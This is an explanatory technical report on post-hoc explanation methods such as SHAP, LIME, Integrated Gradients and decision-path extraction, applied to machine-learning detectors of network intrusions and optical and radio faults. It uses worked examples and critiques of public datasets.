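# Explaining machine-learning detectors of network attacks and faults: what post-hoc explanations show and where they mislead

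## Network detectors and the ways to explain them

Machine-learning detectors of network attacks and faults are models trained to label or score measurements from a communication network as attack, fault or normal. The field includes network intrusion detection, which looks for attackers in traffic, and failure management, which looks for failing equipment in the monitoring data of optical and radio links. In both, the model usually returns a label or a number without a reason. A post-hoc explanation is an account of the model's decisions that a separate procedure produces after training, either by scoring the input features behind an output or by extracting readable decision rules from the model.

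*Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025) reports that only a fraction of network monitoring and threat detection teams used machine learning in the early 2020s, although image recognition had used it for years. Teams have been reluctant to adopt it partly because a model's output is hard to explain, and partly because errors can do serious damage, traffic varies and test data is poor.

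### From captured packets to an alert

On 14 February 2018, between 14:01 and 15:31, a machine at 172.31.70.6 tried one password after another against a web server over SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to a remote computer. Researchers staged the attack for a public dataset, and the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS* page lists its times and addresses. Any connection in the attack can show how an alert arises.

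A capture program stores the packets as they pass. A second program, a flow exporter, groups the packets that share five values: source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol. Each group is a flow, the packets exchanged between two endpoints in one connection, and the exporter summarises it as a row of features. CICFlowMeter, the exporter behind this dataset, treats the direction of the first packet as "forward" and computes more than 80 features, many of them separately for each direction. They include the duration of the flow, the number and size of its packets, the gaps between packets and the counts of TCP flags, the markers that open, close and control a TCP connection. A TCP flow normally ends when the two sides close the connection. UDP, the simpler transport protocol, has no closing step, so the exporter ends a UDP flow after a set timeout,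 for example 600 seconds.

The row leaves out what the packets carried, including the guessed passwords. Omitting the contents makes detection faster, and encryption does not affect the features. Many of the numbers also depend on one another. For example, the largest packet in a flow cannot be smaller than the average one, and a UDP flow cannot contain TCP flags.

Before the row reaches the detector, software fills in missing values, turns the protocol into columns of zeros and ones, and rescales every number to a common range. The detector then computes a score for "attack", or one score for each type of attack, and the system raises an alert if a score is high enough. The person on duty sees two addresses, a time and a label such as "SSH brute force", but not whether packet sizes, timing or just the port number produced the label. *IDSForge* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives blocking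 a client as an example of a high-stakes action that operators should not take without knowing why the detector flagged the flow.

### From a monitored link to a fault label

Fault detection uses counters instead of packets. In an optical network, a lightpath carries a signal from a transmitter through amplifiers and switches to a receiver. The receiver continuously measures the bit error rate, the share of bits that arrive wrong. The service fails when this rate exceeds some limit. An operator who only compares the current rate with that limit learns of the failure when it happens.

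*Failure Management in Optical Networks with ML* (Musumeci and Tornatore, 2026) describes a method in which software summarises the error rate over time by its mean, standard deviation and peak, and a model checks those summaries for signs of a developing fault. The model may detect a current failure, predict a coming one, or identify a failure's cause, location or severity. When the model identifies the cause, its label might be "filter fault in a switch" or "amplifier with too little gain". The raw error curves of those two faults can overlap, so the model needs more than the latest reading.

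Microwave radio links pose a similar problem because their signals travel through open air, where channel conditions vary unpredictably. Musumeci, Ayoub and colleagues note that the causes of the resulting outages are hard to tell apart.

### Three kinds of detector

Older intrusion detection systems match traffic against signatures, which are rules that experts write by hand. People can read these rules, but the systems miss any attack that nobody has written a rule for. Trained models don't need handwritten rules, but people can't read them the way they read signatures. Most of these models belong to one of three kinds.

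Tree ensembles combine many decision trees. Each tree classifies a flow by applying a sequence of tests, called the decision path, such as whether the mean packet length exceeds 860 bytes. A random forest trains many trees on different samples of the data and combines their predictions. XGBoost, another common method, adds trees one at a time, training each to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. A person can follow one small tree but would struggle to follow several hundred whose outputs are combined.

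Neural networks pass the features through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and training adjusts the weights. They contain no explicit tests on feature values that a person could read, but a program can calculate how the output would change if one input changed slightly. Several explanation methods use this calculation.

Both kinds usually learn from labelled flows. They are accurate on the attacks in their training data but, as Fu and colleagues point out, often generalise poorly to new ones.

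Anomaly detectors train only on normal data and flag whatever departs from it. Many are neural networks too, so their training is what distinguishes them. A common design is the autoencoder, a network that compresses each input and then tries to rebuild it. After training on normal flows, it rebuilds similar flows well and unfamiliar ones badly. The rebuilding error is the anomaly score, and the system raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. The output therefore doesn't include an attack type. An explanation has to identify what was unusual about the flow, which depends on the normal traffic used for comparison.

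The detection threshold determines how many false alarms people must read. Goldschmidt and Chudá give an example with 100 normal flows for every attack. A detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal flows produces 100 false alarms for every 99 real ones. About half of the work on alerts is then dismissing false ones, and attaching a reason to each alert might shorten that work.

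### Public datasets and their labels

Researchers need traffic with labelled attacks, and real traffic of this kind is scarce. Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2025), in *ConCap*, consider the ideal source to be traffic captured from the network that the detector will protect. However, privacy often rules this out, and an organisation may refuse to let researchers attack its equipment. Labelling is also slow. The *Technical Report* (2025) on a newer dataset, WEB-IDS23, explains that an existing signature system cannot do the labelling because it would miss attacks for which it has no pattern. Experts can also disagree about what counts as malicious, and an infected computer still sends harmless traffic along with the malicious traffic. Of the 89 public datasets that Goldschmidt and Chudá surveyed, 17% contain normal traffic that is entirely real.

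Most researchers therefore use traffic from testbeds, purpose-built networks where scripts imitate users and experimenters launch the attacks. Four such datasets recur in work on explanations. The figures below come from Goldschmidt and Chudá, whose feature counts include the label columns.

| Dataset | Year of traffic | Source of traffic | Records | Features | Attack types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
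| NSL-KDD | 1998 | Emulated air force base | 148,500 | 43 | 32 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 2015 | Commercial traffic generator | 2.54 million | 49 | 9 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 2017 | Small physical testbed | 3.1 million | 79 | 14 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 2018 | Virtual network in Amazon's cloud | 16.2 million | 84 | 14 |

CIC-IDS-2017 was built in a typical way. According to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* page, software imitated the web, email and file-transfer habits of 25 users over five working days in July 2017. Monday had no attacks. From Tuesday, the experimenters ran attacks on a schedule, including SSH password guessing from 14:00 to 15:00 on Tuesday and several denial-of-service tools on Wednesday morning. They then used each flow's time, addresses, ports and protocol to label it. The 2018 dataset repeated the method on a larger scale,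 with 50 machines attacking a simulated company of 420 computers and 30 servers.

A label of this kind records that a flow fits the attack timetable. Nobody inspected the flow, so a harmless connection between the same two machines in the same hour can be marked as an attack. Goldschmidt and Chudá identify this method as a source of mislabelling. Users of the two Canadian datasets also found duplicated packets and wrongly built flows, and other researchers have since published repaired versions. Most recent studies that use CIC-IDS-2017 still use the original version.

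The other two datasets also have weaknesses. UNSW, the Australian university that created UNSW-NB15, describes its normal traffic as real, while Goldschmidt and Chudá class it as emulated and complain that the documentation never specifies the attacks. NSL-KDD is a cleaned version of KDD'99, in which Tavallaee, Lu and colleagues found a huge number of redundant records. KDD'99 was also easy to classify. UNB, the University of New Brunswick, reports that all 21 models in one test correctly classified about 98% of its training records. The simulation used to generate the data also left artifacts. FKIE-CAD's *kdd cup 1999* notes that a single header field, the packet's time-to-live counter, was often enough to identify the attacks.

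These datasets are used less widely than their fame suggests. Among 45 intrusion detection papers from leading security conferences between 2020 and 2023, Goldschmidt and Chudá found CIC-IDS-2017 in 29% and NSL-KDD in three papers. Researchers collected their own data more often than they used any single public dataset. All four datasets are still used to test explanations. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, ran their audit on these four, with a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost as detectors.

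Fault data are even scarcer, because failures are rare in a working network and operators and vendors treat records of them as confidential. Musumeci and Tornatore know of only a few public optical datasets. For one of them, a laboratory in Pisa imitated faults by changing the settings of an optical switch.

### Attributions, surrogate trees and what they explain

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to one output. For the SSH connection, it might assign most of the attack score to the number of forward packets and a little to the short gaps between them. SHAP and LIME are the best-known methods for computing feature attributions.

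A surrogate tree is a decision tree trained to imitate another model's outputs. Each path through the tree is a rule, such as classifying a flow as an attack if it has more than a certain number of packets and lasts less than a certain number of seconds. These rules include cut-off values, which attributions lack. But they describe the tree, which will disagree with the detector on some flows.

An explanation can also be local, covering one decision, or global, covering the whole model. Attributions are local at first, but averaging their sizes over thousands of flows gives a global ranking of features. This average can hide a feature that matters greatly for one rare attack but for nothing else. A surrogate tree as a whole is a global explanation, and the path that one flow takes through it is a local one. *ExAI5G* (2026) uses both a global feature ranking and a surrogate tree of 16 rules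 to explain a detector for 5G networks.

Any explanation can be judged by its faithfulness, meaning whether it reflects what the detector actually uses, and separately by its plausibility, meaning whether it looks reasonable to a person. An unfaithful explanation can still be plausible, in which case experts may accept it and miss the detector's real behaviour. A faithful explanation can look absurd because the detector has learned something absurd, which is what the explanation should reveal.

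The feature ranking in *ExAI5G* may well be faithful to the detector while the paper's interpretation of it is wrong. The top feature is frame.time_relative, which the paper takes as agreeing with the expert view that odd packet timing points to an intrusion. The name comes from Wireshark, a packet analyser, where that field holds the time elapsed since the start of the recording. The third feature, tcp.stream, is Wireshark's running number for connections. Both mostly indicate where in the recording a packet sits, so if the attacks in a dataset occupy fixed stretches of the recording, a detector could pick them out by position alone.

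Some studies measure faithfulness and plausibility separately. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) scored the faithfulness of four attribution methods and separately compared their top features with five that security staff had chosen. All four methods gave weight to those five features but ranked them differently. Agreement with experts is evidence of plausibility but does not show what the model relied on.

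### Who asks for an explanation

In *SoK*, a review of explainable machine learning in computer security, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) distinguish model designers from model users. They add a third group, adversaries, who can study the same explanations to evade detection. Their "model users" include both security analysts and network operators, whose needs differ enough to discuss separately.

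The model designer wants to know whether the detector works for the right reasons before anyone depends on it. Designers need global explanations of the model and local explanations of misclassified cases. Faithfulness matters most, since a reassuring but false explanation would leave a flaw undetected. Designers can work with raw feature names and technical plots. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in communication networks*, Ayoub, Di Cicco and colleagues (2022) took this role for a model that identifies the causes of microwave link failures, using SHAP to select features, inspect the model's mistakes and describe its overall behaviour.

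A security analyst working through a queue of alerts has to judge whether each one is genuine and what to check next, so local explanations are the useful kind, preferably in terms of hosts, ports and sessions. A high score for "fw_iat_std", CICFlowMeter's name for the spread of the gaps between forward packets, helps only someone who can work out from it what to look for in the logs. Nadeem and colleagues found that 58% of the studies they reviewed aim to support model users, yet only 14% tested their explanations on people.

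A network operator has to keep a service running and needs to know a fault's cause, location and severity to choose a repair. A mild fault may need only a restart, while a serious one means sending a technician. Musumeci and Tornatore note that if the model mistakes the cause or the severity, the operator may unnecessarily replace a card in an optical switch. When a model predicts a future failure, the operator has no visible symptom to check the warning against. *An Explainable Failure Prediction Framework for Neural Networks in Radio Access Networks* (2026) calls interpretability essential for timely preventive action in mobile networks. Operators also need to know which outputs to double-check. Ayoub and colleagues propose using the model's own uncertainty to pick out doubtful predictions, which a person then examines with the help of an explanation.

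## Computing which features drove one alert

A feature attribution method compares the detector's output for the flow that raised the alert with its output for a baseline, which is a reference flow or a set of them, and divides the difference among the features. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, liken this to the way people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT differ in how they remove a feature and how they divide the difference.

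### Shapley values and SHAP

Consider a detector that sees only two yes/no features. S is whether the source has sent many SYN packets that went unanswered. A SYN packet opens a TCP connection, so many unanswered ones suggest scanning or flooding. P is whether the destination port is 22, the usual port for SSH. The detector gives these attack scores:

| | Other port | Port 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Few unanswered SYN packets | 0.1 | 0.3 |
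| Many unanswered SYN packets | 0.5 | 0.9 |

An alert comes in for a flow with both features. The calculation starts from a flow with neither and switches the features on one at a time. If S is switched on first, it adds 0.4 to the score and P then adds another 0.4. If P is first, it adds 0.2 and S then adds 0.6. The order matters because the two features together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. A feature's Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is the average amount it adds over all orders. S gets 0.5 and P gets 0.3, which add up to 0.8, the difference between the score with both features (0.9) and the score with neither (0.1).

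For a detector with M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [k! (M − k − 1)! / M!] × [v(C with i) − v(C)]

The sum runs over every coalition C, meaning every set of features without i. The number of features in C is k, and v(C) is the detector's output when only those features keep their actual values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which the features in C, and no others, come before i.

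Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this formula. They showed that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores and the baseline's output add up to the output being explained; a missing feature gets zero; and if the detector changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition, the feature's score does not fall.

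The proof establishes how to divide the outputs v(C), but not how to define v(C). A detector needs a number in every column, so unknown features can't be left blank. Lundberg and Lee define v(C) as the average output over inputs that share the known values. That average is hard to estimate, so they usually fill in the remaining features with values drawn from data without regard to the known ones, which assumes that features are independent.

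Eighty flow features form about 10²⁴ coalitions, too many to evaluate individually, so software either samples them or uses the internal structure of a particular kind of detector.

### How the baseline changes the result

If we compare the same flow with one that also goes to port 22 but has few unanswered SYN packets, the baseline score is 0.3 instead of 0.1. The two flows have the same port, so P gets 0 and S gets the whole 0.6 difference in score.

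Both results are correct. Attributions of 0.5 and 0.3 explain why the flow scored higher than a quiet flow to some other port. Attributions of 0.6 and 0 explain why it scored higher than ordinary SSH traffic, which is probably what an analyst wants to know about a server that accepts only SSH. The detector still uses the port, but P gets zero in the second comparison because both flows have the same port, so it cannot account for the difference in their scores.

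When there are several baseline flows, SHAP averages the results. If 80 of 100 baseline flows have neither feature and 20 have only P, then S gets 0.52 and P gets 0.24. These sum to 0.76 because the average baseline score is now 0.14.

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, suggest choosing a baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose score is close to zero, such as a black image for image models, so that the attributions divide up the score itself. Network traffic has no obvious equivalent. A row of zeros would describe a flow with no packets, which no exporter would record. After rescaling, zero is a feature's average under one common scheme and its training minimum under another. Real normal flows are easier to interpret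 as a baseline, provided the user specifies which ones were used.

### LIME and its link to SHAP

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to the detector's behaviour around one input. The software makes many altered copies of the flow, submits them to the detector and records the outputs. It then gives each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original, and fits a linear model g to the results. The coefficients of g are the attributions. In symbols, g minimises

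Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where f is the detector and z runs over the copies. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) falls as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, and σ sets how fast it falls. The term Ω(g) penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues use it to cap the number of features that receive a coefficient.

The two-feature example has only four possible copies. Suppose the unchanged copy has weight 1, each copy with one feature switched off has weight 1/2, and the copy with both off has weight 1/4. The best linear fit then gives S a coefficient of 0.53 and P one of 0.33, and it predicts a score of 0.88 for the original flow instead of 0.9. If the copy with both features off has almost no weight, the coefficients approach 0.6 and 0.4. These are the drops in score from removing S alone and P alone, and they add up to more than the whole score. The explanation therefore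 depends on the weighting, which Lundberg and Lee point out is a rule of thumb in LIME.

They also derived the weights that make the same kind of regression return Shapley values, and named the method Kernel SHAP. A copy that keeps k of the M features gets the weight (M − 1) / [B × k × (M − k)], where B is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or M, which forces the linear model to match the detector exactly for the baseline and for the original flow. In the example, the model must give 0.1 with neither feature and 0.9 with both. The contributions of S and P must therefore add up to 0.8, and the best fit to the two remaining copies gives 0.5 for S and 0.3 for P.

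LIME and Kernel SHAP need only the detector's inputs and outputs, so they work with tree ensembles, neural networks and anomaly detectors, even in commercial products whose internals are secret. However, their explanations are approximate. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no linear model will be faithful if the detector is strongly nonlinear even close to the flow, though users can check how well the linear model fits the copies. Tree ensembles are hard to approximate with a linear model because their scores jump. If a detector tests whether the mean packet length exceeds 860 bytes, the coefficient for packet length depends on how many copies fall on each side of 860. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting a LIME explanation adds uncertainty of its own, partly because the copies are drawn at random, which can change the coefficients from one run to the next.

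### Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT

For neural networks, software can also use the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as one feature changes. However, the gradient at the flow's own feature values can be misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. When the feature is 2, the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit for the output it produced. The same problem arises when the attack score for an obvious flood has levelled off near 1.

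Integrated Gradients, their solution, adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's output, and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Software approximates the integral with a sum over steps. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 20 to 300 steps bring the result within 5% of the integral. The exact attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), so users can check the approximation by adding up the computed attributions. If the total differs noticeably from F(x) − F(x′), the calculation needs more steps.

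Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when both are exact. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two features, whose values are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the feature with value 1, because it is the smaller one at every point along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective".

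Yes/no features cause another problem because the line passes through values that no flow can have. If a network computes 0.1 + 0.4S + 0.2P + 0.2SP, it produces the four scores in the table above, and Integrated Gradients gives S 0.5 and P 0.3. If the last term is 0.2SP² instead, the four scores stay the same, but the attributions become 0.47 for S and 0.33 for P. They change only because the two networks differ on impossible inputs such as "half port 22".

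DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed, runs only the baseline and the flow through the network, with no intermediate inputs, and records how much each neuron's activation differs between the two. It then works backwards from the output, dividing each neuron's difference among the neurons that feed into it. In a weighted sum, each input's share is its weight times its own difference. At a nonlinear function, the basic version replaces the gradient that other methods would use with a multiplier, which is the change in the function's output divided by the change in its input. DeepLIFT combines the multipliers layer by layer until it reaches the features.

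Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a small network whose output is the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 doesn't change the output, and both gradients are zero. Compared with a baseline where both inputs are 0, the sum is higher by 2 and the output by 1. The multiplier is the ratio of these changes, 0.5, so each input gets a contribution score of 0.5.

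Sundararajan and colleagues note that DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks whose outputs are identical for every input. This happens because DeepLIFT uses ratios of finite changes, which generally don't obey the chain rule. Integrated Gradients avoids the problem by using gradients, which do.

Deep SHAP combines DeepLIFT with SHAP. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes it as an extension of DeepLIFT from a single baseline to a distribution of baselines. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* includes SHAP and DeepLIFT among its four methods, but it computes SHAP with DeepExplainer, the software implementation of Deep SHAP. The two methods therefore calculate their explanations in mostly the same way, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

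Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT suit neural networks, including autoencoders, but not tree ensembles. A tree ensemble's output jumps when a feature crosses a threshold and is otherwise constant, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

### TreeSHAP and absent features

The usual choice for random forests and XGBoost is TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and colleagues developed in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019). For each tree, it calculates what share of all coalitions would reach each leaf, without listing the coalitions one by one, and so computes the Shapley formula exactly. It then adds up the results across trees.

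The result still depends on how TreeSHAP treats absent features, which differs between its two versions. When the path-dependent version reaches a test on an absent feature, it follows both branches and averages their results, weighting each branch by the number of training flows that went down it. The interventional version fills in the absent features from each flow in a separate background set and averages the outputs.

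The two-feature detector shows how far apart the versions can be. Suppose that of 100 training flows, 60 have neither feature, 10 have only S, 10 have only P and 20 have both. A decision tree can produce the four scores by testing S first and then P, or by testing P first and then S. With all 100 training flows as the background, the attributions for the flow with both features are:

| Treatment of absent features | S | P |
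|---|---|---|
| Sample counts, tree that tests S first | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Sample counts, tree that tests P first | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Background flows, either tree | 0.36 | 0.22 |

Every row adds up to 0.58, the difference between 0.9 and the average training score of 0.32. The two trees give the same score to every possible flow, but the path-dependent version ranks S first for one tree and P first for the other because of how it averages. In the tree that tests S first, the counts below "many unanswered SYN packets" come only from flows with that feature, and most of those flows also go to port 22. When S is known and P is absent, the average therefore already includes much of the effect of port 22, and P gets little credit. In the tree that tests P first, the roles are reversed and S gets little credit.

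In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) constructed a similar pair of trees and showed that a training algorithm would be almost equally likely to produce either. The top feature differed between the trees for at least 27% of the data points. The two versions of TreeSHAP agree when features are independent, but flow features seldom are. Packet count, byte count and duration usually rise together.

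Background flows are therefore the better choice for checking what a detector does, since the result depends only on the detector's outputs. However, filling in features separately can create impossible traffic, such as a UDP flow with TCP flags. Filom and colleagues cite the software documentation's recommendation of 100 to 1,000 background samples, and note that the variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of samples. The software's default was the path-dependent version in 2019 and the interventional one by 2023, so the same line of code may have produced different attributions in different years.

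### Explaining an anomaly score

SHAP, LIME and the gradient methods can explain an autoencoder's anomaly score, which combines the reconstruction errors of all features into one number. A simpler option is to skip attribution and list the features with the largest errors. However, a large error on one feature may be caused by another, because the autoencoder reconstructs every feature from a compressed summary of all of them.

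Suppose the numbers of forward packets and forward bytes rise in proportion in normal traffic, so the two features are always equal after rescaling. An autoencoder compresses the pair into a single number and rebuilds both features from it. Then a stream of nearly empty packets arrives, with packets at 1.0 and bytes at 0.2. If the autoencoder compresses by averaging, it rebuilds both features as 0.6, and each has an error of 0.4. If it compresses by copying the packet count, it rebuilds both as 1.0, and the errors are 0 for packets and 0.8 for bytes. Both autoencoders rebuild normal traffic perfectly, so training to minimize the error on normal traffic does not favor either one. An analyst who looks only at the copying autoencoder's errors could conclude that the packet count was normal.

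SHAP can trace the error on the byte count back to the inputs, but the result also depends on the baseline. Here the flow has a packet count of 1.0 and a byte count of 0.2. Against a normal flow with both features at 0.2, only the packet count differs, so it gets the full 0.8. Against an equally normal flow with both at 1.0, the byte count gets the full 0.8 instead. The flow is abnormal because its packet count is too high relative to its byte count, and attribution to single features cannot express that relationship.

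### XION and broken dependencies

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2026), in *XION*, make such relationships the basis of detection. Their method first learns from normal flows which features are directly related once all the others are taken into account. For each feature with such neighbours, it fits a linear regression that predicts the feature from them. The violation score of a feature is

v(i) = |observed value − predicted value| / σ(i)

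where σ(i) is the usual size of the prediction error on normal traffic. XION raises an alert when at least two features have violation scores above a threshold. These scores are what the detector counts, so nobody has to run a separate explanation method afterwards.

The relationships were strong on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where 69 of the 79 features had neighbours and the regressions explained a median of 99% of the variation in normal traffic. The other ten features always score zero, so an attack that shows up only in them has no effect on XION's scores.

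Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani compared XION with an isolation forest, an anomaly detector that separates flows with random tests and flags those that need few tests to isolate. XION caught more of the attacks in five of six categories, including 94% of the flows in a distributed web flood, against 84% for the isolation forest. On SSH password guessing, it caught 50% against 51%, which falls slightly short of the claim in the abstract that XION matches or exceeds the isolation forest in every scenario. XION also raised more false alarms, flagging 22% of normal flows in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 against 14%. If a single violation is enough for an alert, XION catches essentially all of the SSH password-guessing flows, but it then flags 30% of normal flows.

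As an explanation, a violation score has some of the ambiguity of a rebuilding error, because an odd value in one feature can raise the scores of its neighbours. In the example of the nearly empty packets, the packet count and the byte count would both get high scores, since each is wrong given the other. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani use timing as a further clue. In the floods they studied, the number of forward packets broke from its usual relationships before the neighbouring timing and packet-length features did. The earliest violation gives an analyst a place to start, though Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani do not claim that it is the cause.

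XION's developers also applied TreeSHAP to the isolation forest's alerts and judged how well each method's evidence fitted published descriptions of the six attacks. They rated XION's evidence as supported for three attacks and partially supported for the other three, and TreeSHAP's as supported for one, partially supported for four and unsupported for one. Both methods' evidence was only partially supported for SSH password guessing, because flow features do not record login attempts. These ratings measure plausibility, and the developers were rating their own method. The two methods also explain different detectors, so the ratings do not show which explanation is more faithful.

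### What to record with an attribution

To reproduce a chart of SHAP values, another person needs to know the method and software version, which output the attributions explain and, for TreeSHAP, how absent features were treated. Ayoub and colleagues' microwave-link model, for example, gives a separate score to each of six causes of failure, so an explanation has to state which score it covers. The attributions also depend on the output's scale. XGBoost adds up its trees as log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of an attack, and then converts the total to a probability. In the two-feature example, S and P receive 0.5 and 0.3 on the probability scale but 2.62 and 1.77 on the log-odds scale. The share of S falls from 63% to 60%, so multiplying by a constant does not convert one set into the other.

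The record should identify the baseline flows themselves, or at least the rule and random seed used to select them, because "normal traffic" could mean SSH sessions from the same hour or a random sample of a whole week. The number of samples refers to altered copies for LIME, sampled coalitions for Kernel SHAP, steps along the line for Integrated Gradients and background flows for TreeSHAP. For LIME, the record should also include the width σ and the limit on the number of features.

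Feature encoding can give a baseline a meaning nobody chose. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* used alert data that encodes protocols as numbers, 6 for TCP and 17 for UDP, and sets the port to −1 when a group of alerts involves several ports. The study then rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1. If the training data contains any group with several ports, −1 becomes 0, so a baseline of zeros would mean "several ports" in that column. A straight line from TCP to UDP would also pass through the numbers of unrelated protocols.

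The way a feature is encoded can change the scores from some attribution methods but not others. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) explains that a nonlinear transformation of a feature, such as taking the logarithm of a byte count, leaves interventional Shapley values unchanged as long as the detector's outputs stay the same. The transformation changes Integrated Gradients because that method follows a straight path from a baseline to the input, and a path that is straight in log byte counts is curved in byte counts. If software has split the protocol into several columns of zeros and ones, the record should state whether the method replaced those columns together or one at a time, and whether the reported score for "protocol" is the sum of the columns' scores.

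## Extracting readable decision paths from a detector

If the detector is a single small decision tree, the path a flow takes through it, including the cut-off values, explains the verdict. A surrogate tree can provide a path for a forest or a neural network, but the detector may not decide in the same way.

### Reading a path in a single tree

Consider a detector that consists of one small tree. It first tests whether a flow carries more than 10,000 bytes. High-byte flows are always attacks. For low-byte flows, the tree also tests the destination port, and only flows to port 22 are attacks. The tree has three paths:

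| Byte count | Destination port | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| High | Not tested | Attack |
| Low | 22 | Attack |
| Low | Any other | Normal |

To read a path, an analyst starts at the first test, follows the answers for the flow, and joins the tests with "and". *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026), a tool for querying decision trees, treats the resulting rule as the explanation of the verdict. Larger trees often test one feature several times, and those tests combine into a range. For example, "mean packet length above 860 bytes" and "at most 1,200 bytes" together mean a length between 860 and 1,200 bytes. The leaf at the end of the path also has a confidence, the estimated probability that a flow reaching it belongs to the predicted class. A rule with a confidence of 55% deserves less trust than one with 99%.

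For a low-byte flow to port 22, the path gives the rule "low byte count and port 22, therefore attack". The rule is true, but the port alone determines the verdict, because the detector also classifies high-byte flows to port 22 as attacks. An analyst reading the rule could easily conclude that the low byte count helped to cause the alert, perhaps because short connections suggest failed logins. If anything, a low byte count favours a "normal" verdict, because no flow can be classified as normal without one.

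### Tests that do not matter

*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) uses a tree of this shape as an example. It calls a path redundant if some of its tests guarantee the verdict without the rest.

The method drops one feature at a time and checks whether the flow could then reach a leaf with a different verdict. In the example, the only "normal" leaf requires a port other than 22. The flow uses port 22, so it cannot reach that leaf whatever its byte count, and the byte test is unnecessary. If the port could also take any value, the flow could reach the "normal" leaf, so the port test has to stay.

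Testing the port first would only move the problem. The low-byte flow to port 22 would then have a path with a single test, but a high-byte flow to another port would get the rule "port other than 22 and high byte count", in which the port is irrelevant. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that for some detectors no order of tests avoids redundancy. Take a detector that raises an alert if at least one of m warning signs is present:

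f = x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ … ∨ xₘ

Whichever order the tree tests the signs in, it can raise an alert as soon as one is present, but it must keep testing while all the signs so far are absent. The tree must therefore have a path on which the first m − 1 signs are absent and the last one is present. That path has m tests, although the last one is enough for the alert. With 20 signs, an analyst would read 19 irrelevant conditions before the one that triggered the alert.

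Redundant paths are also common in trees trained on real data. Across public datasets, most of them unrelated to networks, Izza and colleagues found that an average of 32% of paths were redundant in trees from one training program, limited to six levels of tests, and 47% in trees from another. In the trees they examined from programs that search for the smallest accurate tree, between 55% and 75% of paths were still redundant. Removing the unnecessary tests took well under a second per tree on average, so there is little reason to leave them in.

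A long path can have several minimal explanations. The 2022 paper includes a tree for a dataset called kddcup, apparently the KDD'99 intrusion data. Three paths in the tree were 23 to 27 tests long, and 11 to 13 features were enough to guarantee the classification. Two of these paths each had 16 minimal sets of features, and the third had eight. A program that displays only one of these sets gives a correct explanation but leaves out the others.

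The method also lets a dropped feature take any value, including values that could not occur with the others in a real flow. Izza and colleagues describe a version that accepts rules to exclude such combinations. If a rule states that only TCP flows can have a SYN flag, a path that requires both TCP and a SYN flag can be shortened to require only the SYN flag.

The full path shows how the tree classified a flow, which helps a designer check the tree. The shortened path is more useful to an analyst who wants to know what made the flow suspicious.

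### Why a forest has no single path

In a random forest, each flow takes a separate path through every tree. *UNAD+* (Alzubi and Stahl, 2026), an intrusion detection framework, uses a forest of 100 trees with up to 10 levels of tests for CIC-IDS-2017 and one of 300 trees with up to 15 levels for NSL-KDD. One flow can therefore pass through as many as 1,000 tests in the smaller forest and 4,500 in the larger. No single path determines the classification, because the other trees can outvote the tree it belongs to. Joining all of a flow's paths with "and" would give a correct rule, but it would be too long to read.

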